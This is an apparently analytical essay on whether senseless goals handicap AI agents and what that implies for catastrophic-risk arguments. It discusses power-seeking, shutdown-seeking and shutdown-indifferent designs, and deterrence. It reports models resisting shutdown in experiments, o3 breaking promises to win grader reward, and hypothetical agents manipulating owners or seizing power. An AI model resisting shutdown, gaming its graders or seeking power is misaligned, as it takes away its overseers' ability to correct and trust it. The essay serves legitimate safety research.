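The clearest losses in these studies come from preferences that conflict over time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and some other amount in one to 60 months, then used the answers to work out how quickly the value of money fell with delay. A hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit generally improved with model size. The researchers see this as evidence that the models give considerable weight to the distant future.

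The larger models' hyperbolic discounting could also mean that they have time-inconsistent preferences, as hyperbolic discounters usually do. But Mazeika and colleagues did not ask any model to choose again months later. An agent that permanently kept its first-day time preferences, like the one Miller and Yampolskiy imagined rewriting itself, would give the same answers on that day and never reverse them. The models might also just be imitating people, who tend to discount hyperbolically.

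Experiments with simpler agents show that a reversal of preferences can stop an agent from carrying out its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes tests on a relative of AIXI that could collect a small reward at once or travel to a delayed one. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned to take the small reward for one more step and then leave, but it made the same plan again at every step and never left. Hyperbolic discounting caused no inconsistency at the other settings the researchers measured, so it can make an agent defeat its own plans but does not always do so.

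*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) separates impatience from inconsistency more directly. An earlier method for building hyperbolic agents had them choose the same action whenever they were in the same situation, however much time had passed. Moghimi and colleagues instead let the agent keep track of the time, so it could keep the priorities it had at the start. The time-consistent agents did better than the inconsistent ones in a simple environment and in a set of Atari games.

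The same paper shows that unusual time preferences need not make an agent any worse at finding the best plan by its own standard. In one small example, an agent can go to a target that gives an average reward of 20 after a short delay or one that gives an average reward of 35 after a longer delay. With exponential discounting, the two are worth 16 and about 18, so the agent goes to the second. With hyperbolic discounting, they are worth 10 and about 9, so it goes to the first.

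These experiments support the view that an agent plans worse because its goals conflict, more than because they are odd. However, they involve only impatience, which is an ordinary failing, so it would be useful to test whether the same is true of goals that people find senseless.

### An experiment that would compare goals directly

No study described here compares goals by how rational they are. To do so, researchers could train several copies of one model to run a simulated factory, with the same amount of training for each copy, and vary only the goal:

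| Goal | Does it have an obvious point? | Does the agent's ranking of outcomes change during the week? |
|---|---|---|
| Make as much medicine as possible | Yes | No |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | No | No |
| Make as many paperclips as possible, never counting Tuesday's | No | No |
| Make as many paperclips as possible, ignoring those due on a *future* Tuesday | No | Yes |
| Make medicine for one town until Wednesday, then for its neighbour | Yes | Yes |

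The first two goals would be equally difficult if the simulated medicine and paperclips required the same materials and machines. The agents would have to be language models or something similar, because a small program trained only in the simulation would have no information about what medicine is for. The two products would be interchangeable to it, so researchers couldn't use the comparison to test whether a goal's pointlessness matters. If a goal counted only part of the week's output, researchers could measure how close each agent came to the best possible result for that goal.

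Training an agent with changing goals would take more care. If researchers rewarded it for a single weekly total, they would be training it on one fixed ranking, and the conflict between its goals would disappear. They would have to score each day's decisions by what the agent is supposed to care about that day. They would also have to decide whether the agent should take its later choices into account. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes a similar point about hyperbolic agents, which researchers can define in several ways. It would be best to train some agents with foresight and some without.

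Suppose the factory makes 100 paperclips a day. On Monday, a neighbour offers to trade five extra paperclips on Wednesday for use of the factory on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, the neighbour offers to give the factory back for 60 of Wednesday's paperclips. An ordinary paperclip maximizer refuses the first offer. An agent that never counts Tuesday's paperclips accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and gains five. An agent that ignores Tuesdays only while they are in the future, and lacks foresight, accepts both and ends up with 55 fewer paperclips on Wednesday than if it had refused both. With foresight, it would refuse the first offer and lose nothing.

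Researchers would also need to check that each agent had acquired the intended goal. They could change the agent's circumstances so that pursuing that goal and earning reward required different actions, as Højmark and colleagues did by changing what models believed about the grader. And they should test every agent on unrelated problems, in case training on a strange goal had damaged its general abilities.

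If Bostrom is right, the agents making medicine and the agents making paperclips should do equally well. If abilities and sensible values depend on each other, as Railton suspects, the paperclip agents might learn more slowly, do worse on unrelated problems or drift towards a different goal. If conflict causes the damage, the last two agents in the table should both waste resources, even though one of them makes medicine for people who need it. Repeating the experiment with larger models that can sign binding contracts or edit their own goals would show whether more capable agents avoid the waste and, if so, whether they give up the strange part of the goal or make it permanent.

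## What criticizable goals mean for the arguments that AI could be catastrophic

Until someone runs an experiment like that one, nobody can say whether a senseless goal reduces a machine's planning ability, or by how much. We can still ask how much the answer would matter to the arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Those arguments have several premises, and an irrational goal might affect each differently.

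### Where irrationality could enter the argument

One of the best-known versions of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* sets it out in six steps: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the goals people intend than to build misaligned agents that still look attractive to use; (4) some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control completely; and (6) that would be a catastrophe.

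A shorter version is enough for judging the effect of irrational goals:

1. Some AI agents will be capable enough to overpower humanity if they try.
2. Some of those agents will have harmful final goals.
3. They will seek power over people as a means to those goals.
4. People will fail to stop them.

None of these premises is about whether the goals are reasonable, so showing that paperclips aren't worth wanting doesn't by itself refute any of them. A goal's irrationality matters only if it makes one of the premises more or less likely. The first becomes less likely if senseless goals make agents plan badly. The second becomes less likely if capable agents give up senseless goals on reflection, as Müller and Cannon expect, and replace them with harmless ones. The third might fail for an agent that kept undoing its own work. The fourth could become more or less likely, because a strange goal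 might make an agent easier to switch off but also harder to frighten.

### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The third premise depends most directly on instrumental rationality. Tarsney models an agent that chooses between paths, each leaving it a range of probability distributions over final outcomes. The wider the range, the more power the agent has. He then asks what an observer who knew nothing about the agent's goals should expect it to choose. To represent this ignorance, he draws the agent's utility function at random, under the rule that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely function. An agent that values a cured patient at 1 and a counted grain of sand at 0 is therefore as likely as one that values them the other way round.

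If one path offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the path widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to take it and would accept at least a small risk to do so.

Real choices are rarely that simple. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another path lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will take the first path, while an agent that only wants to bring one about will take the second, because 1/2 is better than 1/3. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents would do.

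Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be very well placed to get whatever it wanted. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to pursue it. He thinks we may be able to infer much less about agents from the usefulness of power in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for so much of it.

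A sand-counting machine would therefore have the same kind of reason to seek power as a machine that wanted to cure diseases. But Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its goals will not change, which may not hold for some criticizable goals. Hedden's young nobleman, who expects to become a fervent rightist, might prefer to be poor at sixty. A machine that expected its goals to reverse might likewise avoid building up resources that its later self would use against its present aims, though it would still want power that it could use immediately or commit to those aims in advance. A machine with a pointless but stable goal would not have this reason to hold back.

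### Whether capable systems would want anything so extreme

An agent that would benefit from power will not necessarily do terrible things to get it. Thorstad separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents reach many different goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument requires, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

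For the same reason, a small fault in an agent's goals is not enough to make it dangerous. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be a threat of the kind Carlsmith describes, an agent would have to care far too little about humanity losing control, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

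Researchers have examples of machines learning the wrong goals. In one, designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* replies that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand a lot about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, a scenario the AI researcher Stuart Russell had used as a warning. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

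The answer is better evidence of what the model understood than of what it would do. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested could presumably have explained why people should keep their promises, but it usually broke its own when it expected the grader to reward it for doing so. But cheating in a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument needs.

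His doubts don't depend on a substantive condition being correct. If he is right, capable systems will rarely have grossly misaligned goals because they learn from broad human data, not because such goals are contrary to reason. Bostrom could accept this, since the orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible.

Thorstad also criticizes arguments that count possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain mathematical sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open, and so favour avoiding shutdown, since an agent that has shut down can do nothing else. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move between but never leave, and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going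 there. Anyone who objects that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike must accept that the number of states is a poor guide to what real agents will want. A similar worry applies to Tarsney's randomly drawn goals, although he says explicitly that he has not shown real agents' goals to be anything like random.

### Sensible goals can be dangerous

Suppose capable agents did tend to have rational goals. This would be reassuring only if rational goals were usually harmless, and the two properties can come apart:

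| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausibly rational** | Enjoying music | Securing one's own survival and comfort at any cost to others |
| **Plausibly senseless** | Counting one heap of sand, once | Making as many paperclips as possible |

The top right box is the important one. Parfit thought that a person who cared about nobody else might not be irrational, and a machine with the same outlook and enough power could be as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer. A philosopher who thinks it is irrational not to care about others would move this goal to the bottom row. But that is a further claim about what is rational, and Parfit's example of future Tuesdays doesn't support it.

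The goal of counting the grains in a heap of sand is less safe than it looks. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) describes a problem called entrenchment. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips may make them and still think there is a tiny chance that it has miscounted. If it cares only about reaching its goal and is never completely certain of anything, it always has a reason to check again or make a few more paperclips. A machine that wanted an exact count of the sand could similarly spend the world's resources on recounting it. Its goal is harmless only if something limits the effort, such as a deadline or a rule that one count is enough. Such a limit makes the goal safer whether or not it makes counting sand any more sensible.

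If senseless goals handicapped agents, developers who kept the most capable systems would tend to discard those with senseless goals, perhaps without knowing what any of the goals were. This would reduce the share of dangerous systems only if sensible goals were dangerous less often than senseless ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate systems have senseless goals, 40 of them dangerous, and the other 50 have sensible goals, 20 of them dangerous. Keeping only the systems with sensible goals would reduce the dangerous share from 60% to 40%. But if 45 of the sensible goals were dangerous, because most of those systems were selfish, the same selection would raise the dangerous share from 85% to 90%.

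Nobody knows which set of numbers is more accurate. Railton's hypothesis that ethical learning and other learning have a common root would support the first set. Christiano suspects that human values are more likely to handicap an agent than the goal of making paperclips is. If so, the danger would be worse than either set suggests, because selection for capability would tend to remove the goals people most want machines to have.

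### How much time a handicap would buy

Even a severe handicap may only postpone the danger if machines keep improving. Write C for the capability an agent would have without the handicap, and T for the level at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose that C doubles every six months and that a senseless goal costs the agent a fixed share *f* of its capability. The agent can then use only (1 − *f*)C, so it becomes dangerous when C reaches T/(1 − *f*) instead of T. The delay in months is

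6 × log₂(1/(1 − *f*))

which gives the following results:

| Share of capability lost | Growth needed to make up for it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times | 0.9 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 months |
| 90% | 10 times | about 20 months |
| 99% | 100 times | about 40 months |

An agent that had lost 99% of its capability would seem very weak when tested, but it would catch up in a little over three years.

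The six-month doubling time is only an illustration. If capability doubled once a year, every delay would be twice as long. The calculation also treats capability as a single quantity. It assumes that growth continues at the same rate, the agent always loses the same share, and the dangerous level stays fixed. If any of these three assumptions failed, a delay could become a permanent barrier.

The agent's capability might level off before it makes up for the handicap of irrational goals. If the dangerous level is 100 and progress stops at 105, a 10% loss leaves the agent at 94.5 for good. The handicap might also grow with the agent, for example if longer and more ambitious plans gave its goals more chances to conflict. If a machine's underlying capability doubled every six months, but irrational goals took away half at first, three-quarters after six months, seven-eighths after a year and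 so on, it would never become more capable in practice. Irrational goals might also remove an ability the agent needs. If overpowering humanity takes years of preparation, an agent that abandons every project within a week will probably never manage it, however clever it is.

The level of capability at which an agent becomes dangerous could also rise. If people defend themselves with AI systems that improve just as fast, an agent 10% behind them will stay 10% behind. This gives some protection, but perhaps not much, because luck can easily outweigh a small handicap, as it does in Christiano's toy model.

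There are also reasons to expect less delay than the table shows. A capable agent might repair the conflict that was holding it back and keep its strange goal, as the wavering man would if he could. And the delay applies only to agents whose goals handicap them. A selfish machine with perfectly coherent preferences would become dangerous without delay, as would a paperclip maximizer if Arbital is right that a pointless goal doesn't handicap an agent. A delay of forty months might give researchers time to find better ways of controlling AI, but four weeks probably would not.

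### Giving a machine the wish to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, which looks about as senseless a final goal as counting sand. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment" because a system's owners would not value shutdown for its own sake, but would require the system to do useful work in order to be shut down.

They suggest, for example, keeping the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The owners promise to open the safe once the machine has done enough work, so a machine that cannot hack has to earn its shutdown. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off. The goal therefore works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability, even if the owners never noticed that the machine was developing it.

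Goldstein and Robinson also expect less entrenchment from a machine whose goal is to shut down. Once it has shut down it can do nothing more, whereas a machine that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking them. It is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down, since anything that is thinking can be sure that it is still running.

The main objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that the machine might manipulate people into shutting it down. A system that should be drawing cute animals might draw disturbing ones until its owners give up and switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, because the owners can change the setup and try again. For example, they could cut a misbehaving machine's computing power until it barely runs, so that honest work becomes the quicker route to shutdown.

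This is a good answer when the misbehaviour is producing a nasty picture, but it is much less reassuring if a very capable machine can get its owners' attention most quickly by attacking a power grid. Goldstein and Robinson also mention a machine that regards all its copies as parts of itself and might try to destroy the world to make sure none is left running. They allow that nobody may be able to design a safe enough environment for a superintelligent agent of this kind.

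The proposal also depends on how people behave. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) sets out the assumptions needed for it to guarantee safety, and regards them as strong. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which a machine can already reach the button. Developers must test a machine between those two levels before they build a more powerful one. That machine must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger machines. The last assumption seems especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to make the button harder to reach instead of stopping.

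Training might also produce a slightly different goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown as well as shutdown itself. It could then have a reason to stay on indefinitely so that it can keep taking those steps.

### Leaving gaps in a machine's preferences

Another proposal is to change the structure of an agent's preferences without changing its goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One way to avoid this result is to drop the condition that the agent's preferences are complete. Roughly, if an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, it will prefer an improved version of either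 one to the other.

People's preferences often don't work like this. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the example of someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. This person would always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, but may still pick at random between mint with chocolate chips and pistachio. Thornley wants to train agents to have a much larger gap of this kind in their preferences. They would have preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad. He argues that a competent agent like this would never give anything up just to change how long it was likely to run.

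One of his examples is a paperclip maximizer that can either allow its owners to shut it down or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the two choices separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives one paperclip instead of none if shutdown comes early, and three instead of two if it comes late, so the agent allows it. Its only goal is still to make paperclips, so the method could work even if developers had failed to give the machine a sensible goal.

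Some philosophers would call these preferences irrational, because money pumps can exploit agents with gaps in their preferences. Thornley answers that such an agent could protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal proof that a suitable choice rule prevents exploitation. Others think it is irrational to let past events affect one's preferences in this way. Thornley says it "matters little" whether they are right, as long as engineers can train machines to do it.

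Early results are modest but encouraging. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained simple game-playing agents and four language models with a version of this method. They then gave the language models unfamiliar problems in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The share of answers in which they chose to do so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with a conventional reward, but still well above zero.

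The main objection is that the method makes agents less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game, but an agent with no preference between the two lengths extends it about half the time, and so collects 1.5 coins on average. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the second agent would still play the short one half the time and collect almost 500 fewer coins on average than the ordinary agent.

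Thorstad compares this agent to a man who reasons that he will have more money if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already rejected a similar comparison because the tax dodger would much rather stay out of jail, while the agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it loses nothing it cares about. Thorstad and Thornley are judging the agent by different goals. It may be planning perfectly well by its own preferences, but an owner who wanted coins would have good reason to complain.

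Thorstad also doubts that such a sacrifice is necessary. His dog eats disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. An AI agent that cared even moderately about people's wishes might likewise shut down when urgently asked to, especially since the request would be evidence that something was badly wrong. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models kept working between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a serious problem, because the task was harmless and most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

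How much usefulness to give up presumably depends on how much one trusts the machine's goals. Thornley's method could waste a great deal of good work if the machine reliably cares about people, but losing half the coins seems acceptable if it might secretly want only paperclips. Thornley presents the method as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents that do what people want or that are reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

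### Deterring an agent that does not mind losing

Deterrence is another way to stop an agent, but strange preferences could make an agent harder to deter. Tarsney's exception for agents that would face serious consequences for seeking power helps only if they care about those consequences.

Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make 40 billion paperclips if it keeps working quietly and 100 billion if it seizes power. If it tries and fails, people will destroy its factories and it will make none. Its expected total from trying is 100 billion times its chance of success, so it will try only if that chance is above 40%. Better defences could keep the chance below 40%. But suppose the only penalty people can impose is to close the factories on Tuesdays, and the machine never counts Tuesday's paperclips. Failure would then leave it with the same 40 billion as working quietly, so it will try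 even if its chance of success is one in a million.

Under both safety proposals, the threat of being switched off would not deter a machine from misbehaving. A shutdown-seeking machine would treat the threat as an offer of a reward for misbehaving. Thornley's agent would ignore it. If the agent could make more paperclips by stealing wire, it would expect to gain from stealing whether it ran for a week or a year, and it would give no weight to stealing making the shorter run more likely. Its owners could still switch it off after the theft, and it would not give up any paperclips to stop them.

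An agent can be deterred only if it cares about something it could lose, and most agents with goals do. A machine that did not care what happened on Tuesdays would still take seriously a threat to close its factories on Wednesdays. The difficulty is knowing what to threaten. People can usually guess what a selfish dictator fears, because they fear much the same things. If a machine's goals made no sense to them, they would have to find out what it minded losing before it decided to act.
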